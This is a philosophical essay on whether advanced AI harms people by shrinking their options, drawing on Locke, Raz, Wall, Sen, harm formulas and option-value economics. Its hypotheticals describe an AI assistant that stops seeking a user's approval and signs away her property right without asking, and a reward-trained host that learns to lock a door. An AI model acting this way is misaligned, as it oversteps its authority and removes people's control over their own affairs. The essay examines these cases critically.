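# Loss of options as a harm from advanced AI: option value, empowerment and disempowerment

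## What options are and what it means to lose them

An option is something a person can do or bring about, whether or not they ever choose it. A person's option set is all the options they have at a given time. Option sets shrink for many reasons, including age, poverty, bad laws and commitments such as a good marriage, and philosophers and economists have long argued over when the shrinking is a loss. Advanced AI adds a new case, in which a system leaves people at least as comfortable as before while fewer and fewer results depend on what they decide. Writers on AI risk call a fall in what people can choose or bring about "disempowerment", though their definitions differ.

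John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) gives an early and clear example of such a loss. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has been longing to see and speak with, then locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the stay is voluntary. He also thinks the man is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* point out that the man does not know or believe he is unable to leave, since he was asleep when he was carried in. The lock therefore causes him no fear or frustration, and if someone unlocks the door before he tries it, he will never find out that it was locked.

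Samuel Rickless, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, explains the verdict by reading Locke's liberty as a two-way power. A person is free with respect to an action if they have the power to do it if they will to do it, and to refrain if they will to refrain. The man in the room has the power to stay but not the power to leave. Locke says that our idea of liberty "reaches as far as that power, and no farther", in a passage reprinted on the teaching page *Extract 2* (2011). The man's wellbeing is the same as it would have been with the door open, but he has lost the option to leave, which he did not want that evening.

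A person can lose her options to an AI system without being physically confined. Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, lets an AI system run her affairs. It invests her pension, answers her letters, picks her doctor and fills her calendar with people she likes, and it does all this better than she did. At first she approved each decision. Then she approved them in batches, and at some point the system stopped waiting for her approval. She says she is very satisfied, but she has nothing left to decide.

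Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, describes someone very like this, who has few or no significant options but is lucky enough to lead the life they want. Wall grants that such a person may have what the economist Amartya Sen calls "counterfactual freedom", meaning that they would choose what they are getting if they could, and that they are getting it because they would choose it. But they have no control over whether they get it, and Wall thinks their life is deficient for that reason. Many people will be drawn to the opposite view, that Ruth has exactly what she would have chosen and so there is nothing to complain about.

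### Wellbeing, autonomy, agency and power

Four words tend to run together in discussions of people like Ruth, and they name different things.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) sets out an old argument about slavery that gives a reason to keep wellbeing separate from options. If freedom meant that nothing stops you from getting what you want, you could become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Defenders of negative liberty (freedom as the absence of obstacles) therefore count the obstacles to whatever a person *might* want to do. Some of their opponents accept the odd conclusion that people can become free by giup desires, as Stoics and ascetics have tried to do. But people often lose desires because they couldn't satisfy them or because someone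 has influenced them. On the Stoic account, an AI system that talked someone out of wanting to travel would not have reduced their freedom.

Wellbeing and options are harder to separate than Locke's example suggests. Wall counts autonomy as one ingredient of wellbeing, good for a person whether or not they care about it. The capability approach, which Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes it as understanding wellbeing itself in terms of what people achieve and what they are really able to do and be. On either view, Ruth's wellbeing may already have fallen in one respect, whatever number she gives. Anyone who says that a person has lost options but kept their wellbeing is using a narrower idea of wellbeing, such as happiness or satisfied wants, and theories of harm differ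 partly in whether they accept that narrower idea.

Autonomy, in Wall's sense, means leading one's life to a substantial extent on one's own terms, which requires options. Wall takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he still cannot lead his own life there. More options do not always mean more autonomy, though. Someone who marries gives up many possible futures, yet making binding commitments is one of the main ways people run their own lives. Some options also do harm just by being available. Wall's example is the chance to hear the sirens in the story of Ulysses, because their songs overwhelm a listener's capacity to decide anything. A person can also have every option intact and still lack autonomy if someone else is steering what they think and want.

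Ruth handed over her affairs willingly, which raises a question that Wall finds in John Stuart Mill's remarks on polygamous marriage. Mill believed that the women entered these marriages freely and that the marriages were a kind of slavery. The question is whether a life is autonomous if the person autonomously chose it, or only if they go on making their own decisions while living it. Wall takes the second view, because the first would ignore the later loss of autonomy. On Wall's view, Ruth's original consent does not settle whether her life is autonomous, though on the first view it more or less does.

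Agency concerns the goals a person has, including goals that do them no good. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treated wellbeing and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. The capability literature illustrates this with someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice in some of the most dangerous places on earth. The choice leaves her worse off, but she values the freedom to make it. A system that was very good at looking after Ruth's wellbeing might well steer her away from that kind of decision, and so reduce her agency.

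Power is the capacity to bring about what one aims at. It comes in degrees, whereas having an option is closer to a yes or no. Suppose Ruth wants to send money to her nephew, but the AI system that now runs her account rates him as a bad risk. When she ran the account herself, the transfer went through 99 times in 100. Now she has to ask the system, and it complies 60 times in 100. She has the option to send the money in both periods, but her power to do so has dropped by more than a third.

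If the system always does what Ruth asks, she still has the option, because she can ask for it. But she has it only as long as the system keeps complying. Philosophers in the republican tradition, most notably Philip Pettit, hold that this dependence is itself a loss of freedom, since a slave whose kind master never interferes is still a slave. Defenders of negative liberty answer that people in someone else's power are less free only because interference is more likely. They add that nobody can make interference impossible, and that the mere possibility doesn't make us unfree. I am free to walk to the shops even though a stranger might stab me on the way. The dispute matters in practice because a measure based on probabilities will give Ruth a nearly perfect score as long as refusals are rare, even if the system could refuse her everything tomorrow.

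Because the definition of an option used here refers to what someone "can in fact do", it ignores the source of any obstacle. I lose the option of leaving my house whether you lock me in or a snowdrift blocks the door. Most defenders of negative liberty would say that the lock makes me unfree but the snowdrift only makes me unable to leave, because they think only other people's conduct can make someone unfree. Friedrich Hayek was stricter and counted only what other people do on purpose. Ignoring the source seems the right choice for AI, because a system might close off an option as a side effect that nobody intended, which Hayek's account would not count as a loss of freedom.

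### Three ways to lose an option

The simplest way to lose an option is to have it removed, as when a shop closes or a bank shuts its last counter. People can also lose a combination of options while keeping each one. An example from the capability literature is a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision. She can hold a job that feeds the family or stay home to look after the children, but she cannot do both. We would miss this if we checked her options one at a time, because each is available.

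In the second way of losing an option, the option stays open, but the person no longer knows of it or can no longer use it. In the reverse of Locke's case, the door is unlocked but the man is sure that it is locked. He meets both of Locke's conditions for liberty, since he has the power to leave if he wills to. But from the second edition of the *Essay* onwards, Locke also held that we cannot will what we take to be out of our power, which is why a man may prefer flying to walking and still never will to fly. So the man in the unlocked room cannot form the intention to leave, and he will stay there unless somebody tells him the door is unlocked.

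Lack of means or skill has a similar effect. Capability theorists distinguish formal freedom from real freedom. Their stock example is a voter whom no one would turn away, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. They use the term "conversion factors" for the things that determine how much a person can get out of a resource. A bicycle gives little mobility to someone who never learned to ride or has no decent roads nearby, or to a woman who lives where custom forbids women to cycle. Ruth keeps every legal right over her pension, but after ten years of not looking at it she may no longer be able to exercise those rights sensibly. She would then have lost most of the benefit they were meant to give her.

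The third way is the hardest to pin down, because the person still chooses but the choice no longer changes the outcome. Suppose the system asks Ruth each spring which of two funds she prefers, but both buttons buy the same fund. Wall discusses a similar case, in which you weigh what seem to be your options and, by luck, pick the only one you actually had. When you learn this, you judge that your choice lacked something.

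One worry about Locke's locked room is that the man's wish to stay cannot cause him to stay, since he would be there regardless. Rickless replies that an event can have two sufficient causes at once, so the wish and the lock both count. If that is right, something can cause an outcome without making a difference to it. Ruth's click caused the purchase, and it is true that she bought the fund, but her choice made no difference because the other button would have led to the same outcome.

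Variations on Locke's room show how the three ways differ. In the last row the door is open, but servants in the hall will carry the man back to the room before midnight.

| Case | Where he is at midnight if he stays put | Where he is at midnight if he tries to leave | What he believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | In the room | In the room | He could leave |
| Door unlocked, he thinks it locked | In the room | Outside, but he never tries | He cannot leave |
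| Door unlocked, servants bring him back | In the room | In the room | He could leave |

The first and last rows look the same at midnight, but earlier in the evening the man with the servants can at least walk down the hall. He has more options than the man behind the lock if we count the actions open to him, but no more if we look only at where he ends up. Neither measure captures the second row, where the only problem is in the man's head.

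### States, actions and rewards

Much of the technical work on options uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error. The system that acts is called the agent. At each moment the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time.

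Suppose an AI system controls the door in Locke's room and gets one point for every hour that the man spends with his friend, over an evening of ten hours. The man is either in the room or outside it, and at the start the system can lock the door or leave it open. If the man is certain to stay, both actions get ten points, so the reward favours neither. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that he leaves straight away when the door is open, leaving it open gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average, while locking it gets 10. Training will therefore push the policy towards locking the door, even though the reward has no term for confinement. The man has no complaint to make, and in nine cases out of ten he would have stayed anyway.

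An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. The door-locking host fits this description, since whoever built it presumably wanted a good host. Misalignment and loss of options can also occur separately. A system that invents figures for a report may be misaligned without taking away anyone's options, and one that locks doors for a jailer takes away the prisoners' options while doing what the jailer wants. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most writing on loss of control is about a takeover by highly capable misaligned systems. They start from what people need in order to set goals and reach them, and conclude that AI far short of superintelligence can already take some of that control away from people.

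The usual test for harm, counterfactual comparison, doesn't settle whether losing the option to leave harmed the man in the locked room. It compares what followed an act with what would have followed without it. If we compare wellbeing, his evening is equally good whether or not the door is locked. Either the lock did him no harm, or harm is about more than wellbeing, or wellbeing includes more than he can feel.

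Measuring a loss of options requires deciding what counts as one option and how much each is worth. The choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid, for example, should not count as much as the choice of whether to vote. One candidate measure from computer science, called empowerment, avoids listing options by hand. It scores an agent by how much information its actions can carry about the later state of the world.

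Such a measure could show that the people around an AI system can do less than they could last year, even if nobody knew the system's goals. To reveal misalignment, though, it would have to tell harmful losses of options from harmless ones. Ruth's option set shrank when she gladly gave up doing her own taxes and again when the system stopped waiting for her approval, but only the second loss should trigger a warning.

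## Whether losing an option harms someone whose wellbeing stays the same

The most widely accepted account of harm rests on counterfactual comparison. Carlson (2018) sets out the standard wording, on which an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been on balance better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the idea in terms of possible worlds, asking whether the person is better off in the world most like ours where the act doesn't happen than she is in ours.

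Suppose Ruth has a lifelong right to live in her late brother's cottage. She has never wanted to live there and never will. While tidying her papers, her AI system signs the right away for nothing, and she never finds out. Her wellbeing is 70 out of 100, and it is also 70 in the nearest world where the system leaves the papers alone, so the system has not harmed her. The same reasoning applies to any option a person would never have used, as long as losing it changes nothing else in their life.

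The example rules out two possibilities. Ruth might change her mind one day, in which case the right has option value and losing it worsens her prospects even if she never moves. She might also have liked knowing that the cottage was there, in which case her wellbeing would differ between the two worlds. With both ruled out, the verdict depends on the theory of wellbeing used to assign the numbers. Someone who thinks that simply having the right made her life go better will assign 71 to the world where she keeps it. Hanna accepts this, and thinks a theory of harm may settle some questions only when combined with theories of wellbeing, desert and rights.

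The account can count even a missed present as a harm. Hanna discusses a case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then changes his mind about giving them to him. If Robin would otherwise have received and enjoyed the clubs, Hanna thinks Batman has harmed him a little. Yet the account implies that Ruth is not harmed by losing a right she already had.

Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. Her bonus may leave her better off overall, but the injury is still what philosophers call a pro tanto harm, meaning a harm as far as it goes. One might say that the lost cottage is also a harm that something else outweighs, but it isn't plainly bad in the way the injury is, unless having options is already part of how well someone's life goes.

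The distinction matters more for AI systems that do people a lot of good. If the system raised Ruth's wellbeing from 60 to 70, comparing her life with and without the system shows no overall harm, whatever else it signed away. We could instead compare her life with what it would have been if the system had withheld only the one signature. Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections, including that the account makes it hard to see how we could harm someone while benefiting them.

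Changing the comparison doesn't make losing the option a harm. On the causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of this account. Other writers compare the person with how she was before the event. Ruth is no worse off on either test, because her wellbeing stayed at 70.

### Formal definitions in AI research

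Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula that an AI system could use when it chooses what to do. Write U for how good an outcome is for the user. The harm of an action, given what happened, is the expected value of

max{0, U(default action) − U(action taken)}

where the default action might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following the usual clinical rules. The maximum ensures that only losses count as harm. Gains go into a separate measure of benefit.

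Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills 50 in 100 untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 in 100 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. An AI system that considers only survival rates would rate the treatments equally. But half of the 20 patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while that of treatment 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues then multiply the harm by a weight λ and subtract the result from U, so that the system avoids doing harm even when an equal benefit would offset it. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

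For Ruth's cottage, the formula gives max{0, 70 − 70} = 0. Raising λ makes no difference because it multiplies zero, so a system could sign away every right that Ruth would never use, however averse to harm its designers made it.

A second example from Richens and colleagues shows how this might apply to an AI assistant. Alice invests $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade, unknown to Alice, that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that is averse only to variance may cancel her investment altogether, while one that is averse to harm, measured against leaving her investment alone, never reduces her expected return. This partly protects what Alice set out to do, but the clever trade counts as zero harm whether or not the assistant asks her first. Richens and colleagues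 note that Alice may mind a loss more if her assistant overrode a bet that would have paid off, but she loses no money in the clever trade.

The formula's U can depend on the action as well as the outcome, so a designer could give Alice a lower score whenever the assistant acts without asking. The formula would then count the lost decision as a harm because the designer had already decided that losing it was bad for her, which is the point in dispute.

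Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition with two main conditions. The act must cause a worse outcome than some alternative would have, and the outcome must fall below a default level, which depends on what the person could reasonably expect. Robin can't reasonably expect golf clubs from a friend, so Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a set every season, keeping them would harm him. People can disagree about the default, but no default makes Ruth's loss of her cottage rights a harm. Even if she could reasonably expect to keep them, her wellbeing is 70 with or without them, so the act doesn't cause a worse outcome.

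Beckers and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car case in which losing an option can count as a harm. The car detects a stationary car ahead, eight seconds before impact. Its design allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert Bob and steers into the safety fence. His injury scores 0.5, where a collision would score 0 and no injury 1. The manufacturer recognises two possible actions, hitting the fence and hitting the other car, and can argue that the car chose the better one. Bob adds a third, alerting him, and claims that he would have swerved round the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If he is right, the missing alert lowered his score by 0.5. If he would have hit the fence anyway, it made no difference to his score, and this definition doesn't count the lost chance to try as a harm.

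The definition does help when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose that Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. On the simple counterfactual account, the heart attack did him no harm, since he would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues get the intuitive answer by holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, so that without the heart attack he would have lived. The same problem arises when comparing options instead of wellbeing. If a rival company's system would have cancelled Ruth's right the next day, she would have lost the cottage either way, and each company could blame the other.

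Some decision aids work by removing options. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines systems that narrow the set of answers an expert chooses from, and how to set them so that expected harm stays below a chosen bound. Under its definition, harm can arise only where the expert would have got the answer right unaided. That seems reasonable for a medical diagnosis, because nobody wants the option of a wrong diagnosis for its own sake. It is less obviously reasonable for a list of jobs or places to live, where there may be no right answer apart from what the person decides.

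### Accounts on which the option itself counts

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), kept the counterfactual comparison but applied it to a person's interests. A person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose depending on how it fares, and to harm her is to set back one of her interests. Because Feinberg was writing about the limits of criminal law, he added that the setback must be wrongful. Nearly everyone shares some interests, because most other aims depend on them. Feinberg's list of these includes health, a minimum income and a certain amount of freedom from interference. On this account, taking away enough of someone's freedom harms her even if she feels no different.

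Losing the cottage probably doesn't set back Ruth's interest in having a certain amount of freedom, since one house where she would never have lived hardly affects that amount. Losing every decision about her money, health and company would set it back. But Feinberg regarded a person's interests as components of her wellbeing, so he would deny that Ruth's wellbeing could stay the same once she had lost all those options.

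Bernard Gert's moral theory, in *Morality* (1998), comes closer to counting the loss of an option as a separate harm. Gert lists five basic harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He includes them because every rational person avoids them unless they have an adequate reason not to. Since loss of freedom is listed separately from pain and loss of pleasure, it is a harm even if it causes no pain, and Gert can call it one without adding up anyone's wellbeing.

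The weak step in Gert's argument is the move from freedom in general to each particular option. Ruth could learn about the cottage and not care, and it would be odd to call her irrational. If a rational person may be indifferent to losing an option, that loss isn't a harm by Gert's own test. He can still say that losing most of her options would harm her, since hardly anyone would be indifferent to that.

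In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz used two examples to explain what range of options a person needs to live autonomously. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to live on, but his only choices are trivial, such as whether to eat now or later and which ear to scratch. A woman alone on a small island is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. Her choices matter, since any of them might kill her, but she can never think about anything except escape. Raz concluded that neither leads an autonomous life, and that an adequate range of options must include both choices that shape a life and choices that matter little.

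Raz's argument about harm then needs three premises: living autonomously is part of living well, autonomy requires an adequate range of options, and the act leaves someone without that range. If all three hold, the act harms her by reducing her wellbeing, even if she is content. On this view, losing an option does not harm her if her remaining range is adequate, so Ruth could lose the cottage and many other options without being harmed.

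In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall accepts the first premise but doubts that adequacy is the right standard. Raz's test was whether people have options that let them exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, using the senses and occupying the mind. The Old Order Amish seem to pass this test, although Wall thinks their community does not support autonomy. The test is also based on drives that everyone shares, but people differ in what they need. And even if Henry already has an adequate range of options, one more that interests him may make his life better. Wall therefore asks which set of options is best for a person, and by that standard someone can suffer a loss while still well above the minimum.

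He also calls some options vital, meaning that a person must have them to go on living the life they have chosen. If a man has organised his life around a family farm, losing it may leave him without an adequate set of options, even with dozens of other occupations open to him. So we can't judge a loss without knowing whose it is. The cottage means nothing to Ruth, but the right to live there might be vital to a niece who had spent ten years restoring it.

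Wall comes nearest to explaining what seems wrong in Ruth's case. He argues that if someone wrongly takes away an option I don't much care about, I still have a reason to resent it, even if my option set is as good as before. People may have an interest in respect as well as in options. On this view, the system (or the company behind it) wronged Ruth by signing away something of hers without asking, whatever the cottage was worth to her. But if the sea had washed the cottage away, Ruth would have lost the same option and had nobody to resent. The disrespect lies in how she lost the option, so it can't show that the loss itself was a harm.

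The best-known example of an unused option that matters comes from Amartya Sen's capability approach. Two people are equally hungry and undernourished, but they have different capabilities because one is fasting and could eat if she chose, while the other is starving because there is no food. If the fasting person loses access to food, she eats as much as before, but she is no longer fasting in the ordinary sense because she has nothing to refuse.

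Sen argued that describing what people do may require mentioning what else they could have done. If fasting is a different activity from going without food, then someone who fasts and loses the option to eat is no longer doing the same thing, and the loss affects her wellbeing. Sen also allowed that being able to eat could be valuable apart from this, in which case it counts as a freedom in addition to wellbeing.

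The example is harder to judge if she doesn't know that the food has gone. Suppose someone empties her kitchen at night and she never opens the cupboard. She still decides each morning not to eat, as resolutely as before, and her fast seems to keep whatever spiritual worth it had. Ruth is in the same position with the cottage. Sen's example is most convincing where people know their options and their refusal means something to them, and many of the options that an AI system might quietly close don't meet those conditions. Sen also did not think that every extra option adds to freedom, a point discussed under how to compare option sets.

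### The case against counting every option

Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) that having more choices is often no improvement and sometimes a burden. Deciding takes time, effort and information. A person also isn't responsible for an outcome she can't change, but once she can change it, others may blame her for not doing so or press her to choose as they would. A sensible person might therefore prefer fewer options. Dworkin did value choice, but he thought much of its value to us lies in being recognized as the kind of creature that can make choices. This is close to Wall's point about respect, and it gives no reason to regret each lost option.

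Some options may not be worth having. Raz held that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options, since it has value only in the pursuit of something good. On his view, a system that stopped Ruth from cheating her neighbour would take nothing of value from her. Wall disputes this with Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them was wrong, but Wall argues that Gauguin still had an interest in being able to go, because painting was central to his life. On Wall's account, he had no claim on anyone to provide that option. If Wall is right, closing off a bad option can take something of value from a person and still be justified.

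Dworkin's points about the burden of deciding resemble what psychologists call "choice overload", in which a larger assortment leaves people less satisfied or less likely to choose at all. In the best-known study, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a food shop. About 30 per cent of the customers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24.

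Later work suggests that result is not typical. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was close to zero (0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12), but results varied widely, with overload in some studies and a preference for more choice in others. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants to explain this variation. They found more overload when the assortment was complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or their goal was to choose rather than just browse. After accounting for these conditions, they found that assortment size had a significant effect.

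So neither "more is better" nor "less is better" holds in general, at least for consumer goods. This finding is only weak evidence against the view that losing options can be a harm. Nearly all these experiments compare a few options with many, whereas Raz's man in the pit has hardly any that matter. They also measure purchases and satisfaction, and if losing an option can harm people without making them less satisfied, measuring satisfaction won't detect that harm. The experiments do support Dworkin's practical point that a helper who cuts 24 jams to 6 may be helping people, especially if they can still ask for the rest.

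### What people will give up to decide for themselves

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, the economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tried to measure how much people value making a decision, apart from the money it brings in. This is difficult because people often keep decisions rather than delegate them simply because they expect to decide better.

The experimenters paired participants as "principals" and "agents". Whoever held the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal began with the decision right and stated the minimum effort an agent would have to put in for her to give it up. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between deciding for herself and leaving the decision to the agent. Each alternative was in effect a gamble with known chances and payoffs. The experimenters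 later offered her both gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached, and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to her.

If people cared only about money, the two lotteries would have been worth the same. On average, the lottery that corresponded to giving up the decision was worth about 17 per cent more. Someone whose own gamble was worth 100 points would therefore hand over the decision only for a gamble worth about 117. Bartling and colleagues report that a large majority of their subjects placed some value on decision rights beyond their instrumental benefit.

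This is good evidence that many people care about making decisions themselves, and that they are reluctant to delegate not only because they distrust other people's competence. It doesn't show that losing a decision is a harm, because people can want things that do them no good. If wellbeing consists in getting what we want, taking away a decision that someone wanted to keep lowers her wellbeing, and the counterfactual account can count that as an ordinary harm. If wellbeing is happiness, the 17 points may reflect a mistake by the participants. The participants also knew about the decision and would have made it if they had kept it, so the result has little bearing on a right like Ruth's, which she would never have exercised.

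The result is also relevant to the most extreme claim in this debate, that no compensation could be enough for the loss. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI far more intelligent than people and perfectly aligned with their interests. It makes better decisions about careers, money and partners, so people hand over more and more of their decisions, their skills decay, and institutions come to prefer its judgement to theirs. Krook holds that this would be a catastrophe even if everything turned out well, because the loss of autonomy is a harm for which "no reward can adequately compensate".

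Krook's main support for that premise is the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. Krook answers with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. This is a good answer to the slave owners, but it denies that the slaves were happy, so it can't show that losing autonomy is a harm when wellbeing stays the same. Krook's other main analogy, the conservatorship under which Britney Spears's father controlled her money, work and daily schedule for thirteen years, has the same problem. Unlike Ruth, who says she is very satisfied, Spears told the court that she wanted her life back.

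Taken literally, the premise also rules out too much. Krook describes a self-driving car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday because rain has made the roads dangerous. He also cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Missing a party is a real loss of freedom, but a much lower chance of serious injury could easily make up for it. Bartling and colleagues' subjects were also willing to give up decisions for a price, which was modest on average. The premise is far more plausible if it covers only the loss of autonomy as a whole.

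But in Krook's story, people hand over one decision at a time. If the premise covers each small loss, it is false, and if it covers only the total, it doesn't help anyone choose which decision to keep. The premise is also in tension with his assumption that deciding for oneself will become "illogical" once an AI gets better results. If autonomy were worth more than any reward, keeping it would never be illogical. Krook can reply that people give up liberty out of tiredness and love of convenience, as he says they already do, but then they are making a mistake that the AI's better results don't justify.

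He would do better to start from a weaker premise, that losing control over most of one's life is a grave harm and that modest gains in comfort don't make up for it. Feinberg, Gert, Raz and Wall could all accept it. On this premise, Ruth could still delegate her taxes, and she would have a reason to object well before she had nothing left to decide.

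## The value of keeping options open under uncertainty

An option can be worth keeping even if choice has no value in itself, because people rarely know what they will want later. Ruth, for example, may use her right to live in her late brother's cottage after all. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that she will some day be unable to climb her own stairs, and that moving to the cottage would then raise her wellbeing by 30 points. The right is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 points to her on average, so a system that signs it away lowers her expected wellbeing by 3 points.

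Economists worked out a more general version of this argument in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a developer who doesn't yet know how much people will come to value a wilderness. The developer can wait and build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been built on. If people will know more next year, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits misses, so it can be right to postpone a project even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

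Arrow and Fisher called this extra value "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for what risk-averse people would pay to be sure of having something available. Their result holds even without risk aversion. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This report always uses "option value" in that sense.

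### A worked example

Suppose an irreversible step pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. Its expected value today is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

which is better than doing nothing. But suppose that waiting a year costs 10 and reveals which case holds. Someone who waits can take the step in the good case and leave it alone in the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

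Waiting for the news avoids a 0.4 chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 40. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay itself causes a loss of less than 40.

The advantage of waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and learning together. If the step were certain to yield 100, there would be nothing to find out. If the year brought no news, waiting would lose 10. And if people could undo the step for free once the news came in, it would be better to take it now and undo it in the bad case. That plan is worth 60 and avoids the loss from waiting.

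Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. But people often learn only by trying. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but that someone can take a tenth of the step first, find out at once which case holds, and complete the step only if the news is good. This approach is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, much more than taking the whole step without a trial. Similarly, a company that wants to know how a new AI system behaves among millions of users won't learn much by holding it back, but might by releasing it to a limited group. However, if a tenth of the step could cause the whole loss, the trial would be no safer than the full step.

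In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann showed that some of his conclusions about option value hold when land must be either fully developed or left undeveloped, but need changing when people can develop any fraction of it.

### Preference for flexibility

The worked example requires a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) starts instead from how people rank sets of options when they pick a set now and one item from it later. For example, someone might book a restaurant today and order tomorrow. If she knows exactly what she will want, she needs only that dish on the menu, but if she is less sure, she may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them.

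Kreps assumed that adding dishes to a menu never makes it worse. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. He proved that people who rank menus this way behave as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the worth of its best dish under each taste.

Suppose that tomorrow Ruth is equally likely to be in either of two moods. Fish is worth 10 to her in the first mood and 2 in the second, and steak is worth 2 in the first and 10 in the second. Either dish alone is worth 6 on average, but a menu with both is worth 10, because she can order the one she prefers in each mood. Now add a salad worth 5 in both moods. It adds nothing to the menu with fish and steak, since it is never her best choice. It would raise the value of a menu with only fish from 6 to 7.5, because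 she would order it in the second mood. On this account, an option's value depends on what else is available, and an option she would never choose has no value. Someone who thinks choice has intrinsic worth might disagree about the salad, but could still agree that a menu with both fish and steak is better than a menu with only one of them.

In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. A person can want flexibility without being able to say what she will need it for, as many people do when they keep some savings in cash. In the original theory, many different lists of future tastes could explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) showed in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that a person's rankings of a richer range of sets of options identify an essentially unique list.

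Some models of choice drop the assumption that more options are never worse. A dieter may prefer a café without cakes because she expects that she would order one if she could, and regret it. She distrusts her own later choice rather than lacking information, so waiting to learn more wouldn't help her.

The same distrust can be added to the worked example. Suppose the deciders heed what they learn only with probability q, and otherwise take the step regardless. When they heed the news, waiting is worth 60 before its cost. When they don't, it is worth only the original 20. So waiting is worth

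q × 60 + (1 − q) × 20 − 10 = 10 + 40q.

This exceeds 20 only if q is greater than 0.25. Waiting is worth 30 if q is 0.5 and 10 if q is zero, so people who would ignore the news do better to take the step at once.

### Keeping humanity's future open

Nick Bostrom applied the argument to humanity as a whole in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom thinks we may be badly confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, he argues, there is great option value in preserving and improving our ability to recognise value and steer towards it, an ability that an existential catastrophe would permanently end.

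Bostrom wants humanity to have better technology and coordination, which would give it more options, but also uncorrupted values and sounder judgement about where each option leads. In the worked example, better values and judgement would raise q. He also warns that some new options could be ruinous. If anyone could cheaply make an enormously powerful weapon that nobody could defend against, every individual would have gained an option, but civilisation would probably not survive.

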